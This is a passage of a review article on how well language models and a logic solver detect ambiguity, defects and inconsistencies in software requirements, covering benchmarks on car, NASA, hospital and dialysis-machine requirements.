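They tested the idea on QuRE, a Mercedes-Benz data set published by Femmer and colleagues. It contains 2,111 English requirements with weak words. Software testers at the company had judged 633 of the uses defects and 1,478 harmless. In unclear cases, up to three experts negotiated a verdict. No figures remain on how often they agreed, but the company used the labels for five years to check that a contractor's tool met its agreed accuracy.

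The pairs below show what the testers had to distinguish:

| Weak word | Harmless | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| adequate | The contractor must ensure adequate test resources for every market version | The system must give the driver adequate information in abnormal conditions |
| special | The contractor must show special equipment in the pin assignment | The component must provide a special sound setting for speech |

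Grammar does not distinguish the two columns. A tester presumably knows what special equipment is and that "adequate information" gives no basis for a test. The labels cover only the weak word, so "harmless" does not mean that the requirement is sound. One entry that the testers passed states that a window is closed if a value is "less than or equal to tbd". They were judging only the word "closed", which the catalogue groups with the weak word "close", and not the missing limit.

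#### Results

Unterbusch and Vogelsang kept all 633 defects and sampled an equal number of harmless uses, for a total of 1,266 requirements. They used the testers' labels in place of the engineer's feedback. They built stores of 20 to 320 cases from one part of the data and tested GPT-4.1 mini on another. For comparison, they ran the same model on verdicts without reasons and trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on up to 320 labelled requirements.

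| Checker | Precision | Recall | False flags (of 633 harmless) | Missed (of 633 defects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without stored cases | 57% | 99.7% | about 470 | 2 |
| Model with 20 verdicts | 63% | 90% | about 330 | 62 |
| Model with 20 verdicts and reasons | 68% | 97% | about 290 | 18 |
| Model with 320 verdicts | 68% | 91% | about 270 | 58 |
| BERT trained on 320 verdicts | 64% | 80% | about 290 | 124 |

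The counts in the last two columns are recalculated from the published rates. Half the requirements were defective, so a checker that flagged everything would have 50% precision. Without stored cases, the model's precision was only a little higher. Adding 20 verdicts with reasons removed almost 40% of its false flags, and going from 20 to 80 made almost no further difference.

The reasons mattered most for recall. With only verdicts in the store, the model missed 62 defects, and adding the reasons cut this to 18. This may be because a bare "not defect" on a sentence containing "adequate" suggests that the word is usually fine, while the reason explains why it was fine in that sentence.

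Twenty verdicts is a small number, but the researchers chose ten defective and ten harmless cases. If 12% of weak words are harmful, as Krisch and Houdek found, an engineer judging cases as they came up at work would need about 83 verdicts to collect ten defects.

At that proportion, 120 of every 1,000 weak words would be harmful. Going by the rates in the table, the checker with 20 verdicts and reasons would flag about 520 of the 1,000, including 117 of the harmful ones. Only 22% of its flags would be right, nearly twice the rate of the plain word list. The real figure may be better because Femmer and colleagues' data set deliberately includes many difficult cases. For that reason, Unterbusch and Vogelsang warn against reading their results as the performance of a finished tool.

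The engineer would read about 480 fewer flags than with the word list but would miss three real defects. At a minute per flag, that saves eight hours. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how long the three defects would take to repair. Repairs would take 33 hours at the average Bosch recorded for ambiguities that escaped review, but little more than one hour at the median in the Menzies data. A car company might reasonably prefer to have its reviewers read all 1,000 flags, provided they actually did so.

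#### What the test leaves out

No engineer gave feedback in this experiment. The researchers told the model the correct label, the model wrote the reasons, and the researchers checked each one and made small edits. They found a plausible reason for all 240 requirements. Engineers in a hurry might accept a reason that merely sounds right, and the system would then present it as a precedent for similar cases. With this kind of automation bias, one careless approval can affect many later verdicts.

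The store also depends on which weak words people judge. If they review only flagged words, a harmful use that the checker wrongly cleared never becomes an example, so the checker can't learn from that mistake. Having the engineer also judge a sample of unflagged weak words would be an easy remedy.

The checker learns the judgement of the testers who labelled its data, and testers care about whether they can derive a test from the sentence. A programmer or a lawyer might find other uses of weak words harmful. Learning from testers makes the flags more relevant to them, but it does not show that everyone else on the project reads the requirement in the same way, which is what makes an ambiguity harmless.

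### What a good rating for explanations means

Examples also helped in other companies' documents. Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs*, tested language models on three industrial data sets. With ten relevant examples in the prompt, performance at classifying ambiguous requirements was on average 20.2% higher than with none. The gain is hard to compare with the Mercedes-Benz results, since the documents and models differ and QuRE covers only weak words. In both studies, though, a handful of examples per prompt was enough to improve performance.

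The models in that study also explained their classifications. Eight industry experts rated the output for naturalness, adequacy, usefulness and relevance, with an average of 3.84 out of 5. That rating doesn't show whether the explanations were mostly correct.

One reason is that an explanation can be natural, relevant and wrong. For the "special sound setting", a model might write that "special" is clear because it refers to the setting reserved for speech. That could help persuade a reader, but the testers judged the word to be a defect. A model could just as easily explain why "special equipment" is ambiguous, although the testers judged that it was not. Another reason is that averaging scores for four qualities lets good prose make up for weak content.

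To test whether the explanations are correct, researchers would have to compare them with outside evidence, such as how the project's programmers and testers actually read each requirement or what its author meant. It would also help to have experts rate explanations of both right and wrong verdicts. If the ratings don't differ, they measure how convincing the text is, which is a problem because a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict is worse than no explanation.

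### Ambiguities that depend on what readers know

Readers can each find a requirement clear and still interpret it differently. "Real-time analytics on server performance" may mean updates every minute to a system administrator and updates every few milliseconds to a software engineer. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* describes an attempt to find such cases by simulating readers with different amounts of background knowledge.

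A language model first looks for terms that could be ambiguous and writes a question about each, for instance how often "regular" reports should appear. The system searches the specification for an answer. If it finds none, it searches three collections of Wikipedia articles, which stand for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. For one of the test documents, these collections held 99, 5,385 and 31,774 pages. The system takes the three most relevant passages from each collection and looks for a set of three, one from each collection, that are all sufficiently alike. If it finds such a set, it assumes that the readers would agree. Otherwise it flags the requirement.

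The simulated expert is a reader with more articles, not someone with experience of the field. The researchers do not claim to model real expertise. They wanted only relative differences in knowledge, which Wikipedia provides for almost any subject. But agreement between three sets of articles is weak evidence that the engineers on a project would agree.

The test used 288 requirements from two American road transport systems. Two specialists, each with five to seven years of experience in the field, marked 76 as ambiguous in this sense. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), and a more senior colleague settled their disagreements. However, the two specialists saw sample interpretations written by GPT-4 while they worked, which may have made their judgements more alike.

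GPT-4o mini, the best of four models, reached a macro-averaged recall of 0.75. This is the mean of its recall on ambiguous requirements and its recall on unambiguous ones, not the share of ambiguous requirements it found. A system that flagged nothing would score 0.5. Accuracy was 75% on one document and 80% on the other, while flagging nothing would have scored about 74%. The test set contained only about 30 ambiguous requirements.

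The system's errors show how much the check depends on knowledge outside the text. It flagged a reference to an interface format, although a separate document defined the format. It missed "data submission errors" because the passages it retrieved from the three collections were all vague and similar enough to count as agreement.

The system also proposes a rewording for each ambiguous requirement, using the specification and the expert collection. The two specialists rated these highly, with every model averaging between 2.7 and 3.0 on a three-point scale for both clarity and consistency with the rest of the document. Some of the rewordings were nevertheless wrong in ways that would have changed the product. One requirement was for a traffic data system to calculate "measures of effectiveness", which the rewording replaced with daylight autonomy, a measure of how well natural light illuminates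 a building. Another rewording turned an instruction to archive cached data into a rule to keep it for at least a week and then securely delete it or archive it further.

For this reason the researchers require an analyst to approve every rewording, although they did not test how many bad rewordings an analyst would catch. Anyone who knows road traffic would reject the daylight measure at once. The retention rule is more dangerous because a client might well have asked for it, and an analyst can't tell from the sentence that nobody did.

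## Ten language models measured against systems engineers' judgements

Weak-word checkers look only for unclear wording, whereas the INCOSE criteria also cover requirements that are wrong or unnecessary. Shefa and colleagues used these criteria to test how well ten general-purpose language models review requirements. The requirements describe a robotic mechanism, which is hardware as much as software. The benchmark scores each criterion separately and repeats every test 100 times.

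### Thirteen requirements and 117 judgements

The requirements come from a NASA design competition for a mechanism on the International Space Station that moves a small mass between set positions and brings it back. The researchers picked 13 at random. Independent developers had already built working solutions from the competition's requirements, and NASA experts had verified them.

INCOSE lists nine qualities that a single requirement should have. The researchers left out two of them, feasible and verifiable, because the project documents contained too little about the builders' capabilities. Three members of the team, two of them with decades of experience, judged every requirement on the other seven. They worked separately, then met to compare how they had interpreted the criteria and agree on one answer.

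| Criterion | A requirement fails if | Requirements that failed (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | no need or higher-level requirement calls for it | 1 |
| Appropriate | its level of detail does not suit the part of the system it covers | 2 |
| Unambiguous | its readers could interpret it in more than one way | 4 |
| Complete | it lacks a condition or detail needed to serve its purpose | 2 |
| Singular | it states more than one thing | 2 |
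| Correct | it misstates the need it came from | 9 |
| Conforming | it departs from the approved sentence pattern or style guide | 10 |

The counts in the last column, inferred from the published rates, add up to 30 defects. All 13 requirements had at least one. Since developers had built working mechanisms from requirements like these, either they worked around the defects or many of the defects were harmless.

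The models could also mark a requirement as having no issues, or report an issue that they could not assign to a criterion. With these two categories, each run produced 13 × 9 = 117 yes-or-no answers, or cells, of which 87 were sound.

Every model received the requirements, a project description, an explanation of how the mechanism would work, and a short definition of each criterion. The prompt included an instruction to be critical and thorough but no examples of good or bad requirements, although examples improved the checkers tested on car requirements and other industrial data.

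### What the models found and missed

In a typical run (the median of 100), Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newest model at the time, found about 10 of the 30 defects (33% recall). It also wrongly flagged about 10 of the 87 sound cells (11%), so roughly half of its flags were wrong. Its accuracy was 74%, the same as a model that flagged nothing would have scored.

The 11% slightly understates Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate because 26 of the 87 sound cells belong to the two catch-all categories, which the models rarely used. On the seven real criteria, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about 9 of 61 sound cells, or 15%. A wrong "no issues" mark also counts as a false alarm, but for a reviewer it has the effect of a miss because it passes a defective requirement. Opus 4.7 did this with one requirement in a typical run.

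The paper's abstract reports 47% recall and an 11% false-alarm rate for the best Anthropic model. In the body, the 47% recall is for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 24% false-alarm rate. At those rates, GPT-5 found about 14 defects and raised about 21 false alarms.

| Model | Released | Defects found in a typical run (of 30) | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
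| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 4 | 2 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 8 | 5 to 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 10 | 4 to 15 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14 | 6 to 19 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 8 | 4 to 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 | 5 to 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 9 | 4 to 19 |

Shefa and colleagues conclude that newer models are not reliably better at this task. Their evidence is thin for Anthropic's models, where the only decline, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, was one defect. It is stronger for OpenAI's, because GPT-5.5 found five fewer defects than GPT-5 in a typical run, with about the same false-alarm rate. A team with a model that works on its own requirements should therefore test a newer one before switching.

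The differences between runs matter more to someone using a model once. The same model with the same prompt found 4 defects in one run and 15 in another, and the user cannot tell from the output which kind of run it was. Shefa and colleagues tried to reduce the spread with GPT-5.4 by changing its temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At the lowest setting, recall still ranged from 20% to 50%.

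An obvious remedy, which the researchers did not try, would be to run the model several times and pool the flags. Pooling would recover defects that only some runs catch, but it would also accumulate false alarms and still miss any defect that every run misses.

### Why necessity and correctness are hard to judge

The misses are spread very unevenly over the criteria. These are the counts for Opus 4.7 in a typical run, recalculated from the published rates:

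| Criterion | Defects missed | Sound requirements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 1 of 1 | 2 of 12 |
| Correct | 8 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| Conforming | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| Unambiguous | 2 of 4 | 3 of 9 |
| Complete | 1 of 2 | 1 of 11 |
| Singular | 1 of 2 | 2 of 11 |
| Appropriate | 1 of 2 | 0 of 11 |

The model missed the necessity defect in all 100 runs, but a single requirement is weak evidence about necessity in general. The evidence on correctness is stronger, with nine defects, a median miss rate of 89%, and no run that found more than one. These two criteria account for a third of all defects and nearly half of the misses.

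For ambiguity, the median miss rate was 50% and the median false-alarm rate was 33%. In a typical run, the model flagged five requirements as ambiguous, and the experts agreed with the model about two of them.

A reader can often see ambiguity in the sentence itself, but necessity and correctness depend on information outside it. For example, the requirement "The mechanism shall return the mass within 60 seconds" is clear, includes a number and states one thing. It is correct only if the need it came from calls for 60 seconds, and necessary only if something in the mission depends on the time. If the crew has all afternoon, the requirement is unnecessary, even though it is well written. To judge this, a reviewer has to trace the requirement back to its source and ask what would go wrong without it.

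The models had some of the sources, namely the project description and the account of operations. Shefa and colleagues attribute the misses to a lack of engineering judgement and of experts' wider understanding. That is plausible, but their later experiment suggests that part of the problem had a more ordinary cause.

### Newer models, with and without the experts' rules

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *MARQ*, gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 13 requirements, again 100 times each. They dropped the "unsure" category, which left 74 sound cells. In a second condition, the prompt also included a checklist of rules for each criterion.

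| Model | Defects found (of 30) | False alarms (of 74) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 with rules | 25 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 20 | 25 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with rules | 27 | 30 | 47% |

Without the rules, Opus 5 found nearly twice as many defects as Opus 4.7 but also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, so half of its flags were still wrong. More than half of the extra defects it found concerned conformity to a style, where it caught all ten defects in a typical run and Opus 4.7 caught five. Opus 5 did no better on correctness, again missing eight of the nine defects, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed six.

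Some of the higher recall also comes from flagging nearly everything. Opus 5 reported 8 of the 11 complete requirements as incomplete, and GPT-5.6 Sol reported all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol also flagged 12 of 13 requirements as ambiguous, including all four ambiguous ones and eight of the nine unambiguous ones, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from its ambiguity flags.

With the rules, Opus 5 went from missing eight of the nine correctness defects to missing none, but it wrongly flagged one of the four sound requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol also missed none and wrongly flagged two. The rules contain no facts about the robot or the mission and only spell out what a requirement must satisfy to count as correct, complete and so on. The prompt must therefore have already contained the information the models needed, but not the experts' way of applying the word "correct".

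This result is less impressive than it looks, because the rules and the reference judgement came from the same people. A member of the team wrote the rules by recording how the reviewers reasoned while they judged requirements, then added guidance from INCOSE and textbooks. Shefa and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a model can reproduce the experts' judgement once it has the experts' interpretation. That is useful to know for a company that wants its own reviewers' standards applied consistently. Nobody has yet tried these rules on requirements that the panel had not seen, or against a different panel.

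The rules also made some results worse. With them, Opus 5 missed one of the two incomplete requirements and one of the two that were not singular, though it had usually caught both before. GPT-5.6 Sol found the one unnecessary requirement every time but typically also flagged eight necessary ones, which a reviewer would have to reject.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, and these may well find more defects. But judging by the pattern so far, higher recall may not bring fewer false alarms or extend to the criteria that depend on the project.

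### An easier set of requirements

In the first benchmark, Shefa and colleagues also tested the ten models on 20 requirements for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. Engineering students wrote the requirements after hearing one guest lecture on the subject, and had 20 minutes to write as many as they could.

Most models did much better on these. GPT-5's recall rose from 47% to 61%, and 97% of its flags were right. The share of Sonnet 4.6's flags that were right rose from 32% to 93%. Shefa and colleagues think the students' mistakes were easier to see, and warn that the NASA results are closer to what practising engineers should expect.

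Part of the improvement, however, comes from the higher share of defects in the student set. The published rates imply that about 105 of its 180 cells hold a defect, compared with 30 of 117 in the NASA set. When most cells are defective, most flags will be right even if the checker is mediocre. If Sonnet 4.6 had kept the same recall and false-alarm rate as on the NASA set, about 65% of its flags would have been right on the students' requirements, so only the rise from 65% to 93% reflects better judgement. A vendor could therefore make almost any checker look precise by demonstrating it on requirements with many defects.

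### How far experts agree with each other

All these scores were calculated by taking the three evaluators' agreed answer as correct, but other engineers might have answered differently. In *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026) asked systems engineers to judge 20 requirements for a hospital system that tracks surgical instruments. Of the 21 who completed the survey, 86% had at least eight years of experience. The share of engineers who saw a problem ranged from 10% for one requirement to 84% for two others. Two engineers picked at random would have given the same verdict slightly less than 60% of the time. The researchers had chosen requirements that language models disagreed about, so these are probably harder to judge than most.

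Levy and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the individual engineers' judgements 85% of the time. This cannot be right, because a model gives one verdict per requirement, and their table shows that even a model that always sided with the majority would match only about 69% of the individual answers. The 85% may instead be agreement with the majority verdict, which would mean 17 of the 20 requirements. In that case, a tool that called every requirement defective would have done better, because the majority judged 18 of them defective.

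Levy and colleagues' other observations are more useful, though the models they tested are old. The models and the engineers often agreed that a requirement needed revision but gave different reasons. The models tended to cite a broken writing rule, while the engineers cited missing context or unclear intent. A score that counts only verdicts would treat these cases as agreement, although the two reasons lead to different corrections. The study also left out the correct and conforming criteria, because judging correctness depends on the underlying engineering analysis and judging conformity depends on the organisation's style guide. In the NASA set, those two criteria account for 19 of the 30 defects.

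Smaller studies give a mixed picture of expert agreement. Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues (2026), in *DeepQuali*, had two experts at each of two German software companies rate the same five user stories. Agreement within each pair was weak, with a Kendall's tau of 0.36 at one company and 0.46 at the other, where 1 means identical rankings. The experts in each pair had different jobs and levels of seniority, which may explain some of the disagreement, and five stories is a very small sample.

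By contrast, the experts who scored user stories for Quattrocchi and colleagues mostly reached substantial agreement before any discussion. Agreement was only moderate for one pair on one criterion, whether a story describes a problem instead of a solution. Some pairs agreed almost perfectly on some criteria, including clear language. These experts probably agreed more because they answered narrow questions within a common framework, whereas the engineers in the hospital survey first had to decide whether a requirement was acceptable at all.

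The exact percentages for the NASA benchmark therefore depend on the panel. If another panel had read "correct" loosely enough to pass all nine requirements that failed that criterion, Opus 4.7's recall would have risen from 33% to about 43% with the same output. Three people who discuss their differences can also settle on one member's reading, especially if that member is senior.

Shefa and colleagues do not report how often the three evaluators agreed before their discussion, or how many of the 30 defects each found alone. Without those figures, the benchmark can't show whether a tool finds more defects than people do unaided, which is Berry's question.

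The study also used only 13 requirements in its main set and 20 in its second, with each set describing one small system. Repeating the test 100 times makes the figures for those requirements precise but not more general. Shefa and colleagues used one prompt, with no examples, and describe their figures as a lower bound. The scoring weights all defects equally, so a lapse in style counts as much as a requirement that would lead the builders to make the wrong thing.

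### Models that find ambiguity almost everywhere

The NASA set contains only four ambiguous requirements. *Orchid*, the benchmark presented in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, has far more because the researchers had a language model rewrite each of 1,304 short programming tasks four times, introducing a different type of ambiguity each time. For example, one rewritten task asks for a list to be filtered for strings containing a "pattern", which could mean a fixed piece of text or a formula that matches many texts. People checked all the rewrites of 328 tasks, which took more than 246 hours.

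The researchers then showed models the original and rewritten tasks and asked whether each was ambiguous. Precision was around 50% for nearly every model and type of ambiguity, and the highest was 58.5%. Since each ambiguous task was paired with its clear original, a model that called everything ambiguous would also score 50%. Claude 3.5 nearly did this on one group of tasks, flagging 97% of those with an ambiguous word and, judging by its precision, about 94% of the clear ones.

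Some of these false alarms may be justified, because the researchers removed worked examples from the original tasks before rewriting them, which may have made some tasks less clear. But that could hardly explain a false-alarm rate of 94%.

The models also struggled to pinpoint what was ambiguous. In one group, GPT-4 called 80% of the tasks with missing details ambiguous, but it identified the right passage in only about 37%. The models often correctly called a task ambiguous but gave the wrong reason, and a reviewer who followed that reason would rewrite the wrong part of the sentence.

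All the models in this test date from 2023 to January 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of nine unambiguous NASA requirements, which suggests that newer models can still flag requirements unnecessarily, although Opus 5 flagged only four.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* also points to a way of detecting ambiguity without asking a model to judge the text. The researchers had each model write five programs for the same task and ran them on the same tests. On one group of tasks, 14% of the pairs of programs that GPT-4 wrote from clear descriptions behaved differently, compared with 28% of the pairs it wrote from ambiguous ones. When programs written from the same requirement behave differently, the requirement may have two readings, and the reviewer can ask the client about the test case on which the programs differ. With GPT-4 the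 signal was noisy, because programs also differ when they contain ordinary bugs.

### Contradictions in rules for AI assistants

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find inconsistencies between requirements. The INCOSE criteria that Shefa and colleagues used apply to one requirement at a time. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched for contradictions in a different kind of document, the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

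These are rules for open-ended conversations, not software requirements, and many are defaults or permissions with exceptions elsewhere in the document. A contradiction between them still means much the same as one between requirements. For instance, one rule forbids comments when a program will read the output, and another requires the assistant to point out false premises. If a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that will go straight into another program, the assistant must break one of these rules.

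The researchers split the document into 405 rules, attached the examples and exceptions that affect each one, and sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 checked each group five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict. Two reviewers confirmed five of the 13 conflicts it reported (38%), and OpenAI has begun discussing them internally.

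Simpler methods did much worse with the same model:

| Method | Conflicts reported | Conflicts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no evidence demanded | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by topic, evidence demanded | 13 | 5 |

The whole-document methods typically reported a tension between two passages and overlooked a nearby exception that resolved it. Grouping the rules without requiring evidence meant a reviewer would have had to read 221 reports to find three real conflicts. Requiring a concrete situation as evidence removed most of that work, and it also lets the reviewer check whether the situation can occur.

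The figures cover only the conflicts that at least one method reported. The number of conflicts that every method missed is unknown, so the test cannot measure recall. Fewer rules in ordinary software requirements have exceptions and soft defaults, so false conflicts should be rarer. But the exceptions may be in a contract or in an engineer's head, where a model cannot look them up.

Xie and colleagues considered translating the rules into logic so that a program could prove the conflicts. They decided against it because translation tends to blur the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and many of these rules depend on those differences. Requirements for a machine with fixed limits and alarms lose less of their meaning when translated.

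## Checking dialysis machine requirements with a logic solver

A dialysis machine has many fixed limits and alarms. It pumps a patient's blood through a filter, the dialyser, where waste passes through a membrane into a warm liquid called dialysing fluid. *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* (Mashkoor, 2016) described such a machine and its safety requirements so that researchers could try out formal methods on them. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Bethel Hall and William Eiers (2026) used 64 of these requirements to test VERIMED, a system in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translates requirements into logic and an SMT solver checks the translations.

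### From a sentence to "if P then Q"

VERIMED needs a list of variables that describe the machine's state. The dialysis list has 85, some true or false (whether the alarm is on) and some numerical (the pressure in a blood line). VERIMED also needs background facts, for instance that flow rates are never negative. The solver can combine the translations because they all use the same variables.

Most safety requirements have a trigger and a response: if P holds, then Q must follow. One example covers a bolus, a single extra dose of fluid, and requires an alarm once more than 400 mL has gone in. In logic it becomes:

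(bolus_active and volume > 400) ⇒ alarm_active

The formula is false only when P holds and Q does not, for example when a bolus is running, 450 mL has been infused and the alarm is silent. At 300 mL the formula is true whether or not the alarm sounds, so this rule alone does not forbid a false alarm. Of the 64 requirements, 39 have this form. The other 25 have no trigger and must always hold. One of them requires the fluid's "temperature parameter" to be between 33 and 40°C.

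### Comparing five translations

When a model translates an ambiguous requirement only once, it picks one reading and the others go unnoticed. VERIMED therefore has the model translate each requirement five times, with enough randomness for its choices to vary, and uses a solver to check whether the five formulas mean the same thing. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* similarly compares several programs written for the same task, but only by their behaviour on a set of tests, whereas the solver covers every possible value.

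Suppose one translation of the temperature rule is 33 < T < 40 and another is 33 ≤ T ≤ 40. The solver runs two searches:

1. It looks for a temperature that the first formula allows and the second forbids. There is none.
2. It looks for a temperature that the second formula allows and the first forbids. It returns 33, though 40 would do as well.

If neither search finds a value, the formulas are equivalent, even if the model wrote them differently. If either does, VERIMED flags the requirement as ambiguous. With the value the solver returns, a dispute about logic becomes a question anyone on the project can understand, such as whether the temperature may be exactly 33°C.

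### Do 33°C and 40°C count as inside the range?

Both formulas are valid logic, so the solver has no basis for preferring one. The answer depends on what the range is for.

Mashkoor's table of treatment settings gives 33 to 40°C as the range of temperatures the operator may choose. Under separate rules for the fluid itself, the machine must disconnect the dialyser from the fluid and sound an alarm if the fluid's temperature falls below 33°C or exceeds 41°C during treatment.

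Since exactly 33°C does not trigger the alarm, 33°C is presumably an allowed setting. An engineer might still object that no heater holds a temperature perfectly, so a machine set to 33°C could keep dipping below the alarm limit and interrupting the treatment. The top of the range has a margin of one degree. Whether to exclude 33°C or lower the alarm limit depends on how steady the heater is and how cold the fluid can safely get, and the requirements don't cover either.

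A clinician would probably add that the ambiguity about the endpoints is almost harmless to patients. The standard setting is 37°C, and the cooler dialysis that some clinics use to prevent drops in blood pressure runs at 35 to 36°C, according to *Does low-temperature dialysis still represent an advantage?*. A tester who checks the boundary still needs the ambiguity resolved, though. The upper alarm limit matters much more to patients, because overheated fluid can destroy red blood cells, a danger that *Hemodiafiltration in Dialysis Practice* lists. VERIMED's comparison doesn't reflect this difference in risk, because it gives a disagreement at one unlikely value the same weight as a disagreement over the whole range.

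### Rewording until the translations agree

Of the 64 requirements, 12 (19%) had translations that disagreed. VERIMED gave the model the competing formulas and prompted it to reword each text as little as possible until repeated translations agreed, which they eventually did for all 12.

This shows that the model now reads each text in one way, but not that its author meant it that way. The new temperature rule, which covers the "setting" and includes both endpoints, fits the source well. At least four other rewordings seem to have changed the rule:

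| Before | After | In Mashkoor's description |
|---|---|---|
| The arterial and venous lines connect to the patient simultaneously | One line connects to the patient if and only if the other does | Staff connect the arterial line, fill the tubing with blood, and then connect the venous line |
| The pump gives anticoagulant at the set rate or the set volume | The pump gives it at exactly the set rate | Operators can also set a single dose by volume |
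| The machine bypasses the dialyser when the fluid temperature leaves "permissible limits" | It does so below 33°C or above 40°C | 33 to 40°C is the range of settings, and the upper alarm limit is 41°C |
| When returning blood to the patient, the pump stops after 400 mL | The pump stops and remains stopped | Staff can repeat the procedure for another 400 mL |

A machine that enforced the first reworded rule would prevent staff from connecting a patient in the normal order. Under the third, the machine would interrupt treatment with the fluid at 40.5°C, although the alarm rule allows treatment to continue at that temperature. The solver would not report a contradiction between these two rules, because the alarm rule only specifies what must happen above 41°C and does not forbid disconnecting at a lower temperature.

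Hall and Eiers intend the user to review the reworded text, but their experiment did not include that step. The reworded text is clear, so a reviewer who doesn't compare it with the original could easily miss that "or set volume" has disappeared. Asking the user before rewording anything would be safer. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, Amazon's Kiro also samples several formalizations but turns any disagreement between them into a question for the user.

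*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for requirements about signals that change over time. In its main example, one signal must decrease "for the next 30 seconds" if a second signal exceeds 0.2. The system asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user answers that it is the first time the second signal exceeds 0.2. The system rewrites the sentence correctly, but its final formula starts the 30 seconds at the beginning of the recording, so they may be over before the second signal exceeds 0.2. Someone therefore still has to check the formula, even when the system asks the right question and the right person answers it.

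Some of VERIMED's 12 flags may not have been about ambiguity. Hall and Eiers report 14 distinct translations for the anticoagulant rule and six for each of two others, although five samples can yield at most five. They also report that 44% of all pairs of translations agreed, but if 52 requirements had no disagreement, at least 81% should have. Both results would make sense if the program counted the parts of a translation separately when the model split it into several statements. Some flags might then reflect how the model divided up a sentence. One flagged rule, about removing too much fluid from the patient, seems to have only one reading, and its rewording changed little more than "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode". No expert marked which requirements were ambiguous, so the flags' precision and recall have not been measured.

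### The four audits

VERIMED also checks the requirements as a set. Each of its four audits takes the background facts into account and searches for a possible state of the machine. Finding no such state indicates a defect.

| Audit | State the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | One in which all requirements hold | Found |
| Vacuousness | One in which the requirement's trigger occurs | Found for all 39 requirements with a trigger |
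| Violatability | One that breaks the requirement | Found for all 64 |
| Redundancy | One that breaks the requirement but satisfies all the others | Found for 62, not for 2 |

The flow rate is never negative, so a rule that begins "if the flow rate is negative" would be vacuous. A rule forbidding a negative flow rate would fail the violatability audit because nothing could break it.

The consistency audit checks whether at least one state satisfies every requirement, so it misses requirements that conflict only in some situations. The 30-day and one-year rules for archived records would pass because a ten-day-old record satisfies both. A solver can prove that they conflict, but only if someone uses it to check a record that is, say, 60 days old.

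The dialysis requirements contain a conflict of this kind. When blood flows past a sensor at 0 to 200 mL per minute, the machine must use 0.2 mL as its limit for detecting air in the blood. At 200 to 400 mL per minute, the limit is 0.3 mL. If both ranges include 200, the machine can't obey both rules at exactly that flow, yet the set would pass the audit because the machine can run at 150. VERIMED found this problem through the ambiguity check instead, where the translations disagreed about the endpoint. The reworded requirements apply the 0.2 mL limit at 200 mL per minute, which looks safer but is still a decision about how much air the machine may tolerate.

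### Two requirements that only look redundant

Under the first requirement that VERIMED flagged as redundant, the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the line that returns blood to the patient falls below a lower limit during treatment. Another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit at all times. If the machine meets this second requirement, the pressure can never fall below the limit, so the first requirement adds nothing.

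Mashkoor's description shows where this reasoning fails. During treatment, the machine moves the limit closer to the actual pressure by up to 2.5 mmHg every five minutes, but always leaves a gap of at least 22.5 mmHg. This minimum applies only to where the machine sets the limit and doesn't guarantee anything about the patient's pressure. If the needle comes out of the vein, the pressure can drop long before the next adjustment.

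The alarm is there in case a needle comes out. When this happens, the patient loses blood as fast as the pump runs, according to the *Renal Association Clinical Practice Guideline on Haemodialysis*, a British guideline for kidney units. At the flow Mashkoor gives, that is about a pint a minute. The drop in pressure should set off the alarm, although the guideline warns that alarms don't catch every case and that staff must keep watching. An engineer who deleted the requirement as redundant would remove this protection.

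The second finding has a similar explanation. One requirement makes the machine bypass the dialyser when the fluid's conductivity, a measure of its salt concentration, leaves the permissible limits. Another requires the conductivity to be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. Together, they imply that the conductivity never leaves the limits, so the bypass is unnecessary. But the source gives 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm as a range of settings, like the 33 to 40°C range, and the bypass is for when the fluid's actual conductivity leaves the permissible limits.

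Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a prompt for review because the solver cannot determine why one requirement makes another unnecessary. An engineer has to decide whether the stronger requirement is meant to rule out the situation or is too strong. Here both stronger requirements are too strong as written, and the alarm and the bypass should stay. The audit flagged the sound requirements, but it was still useful because it led to the faulty ones.

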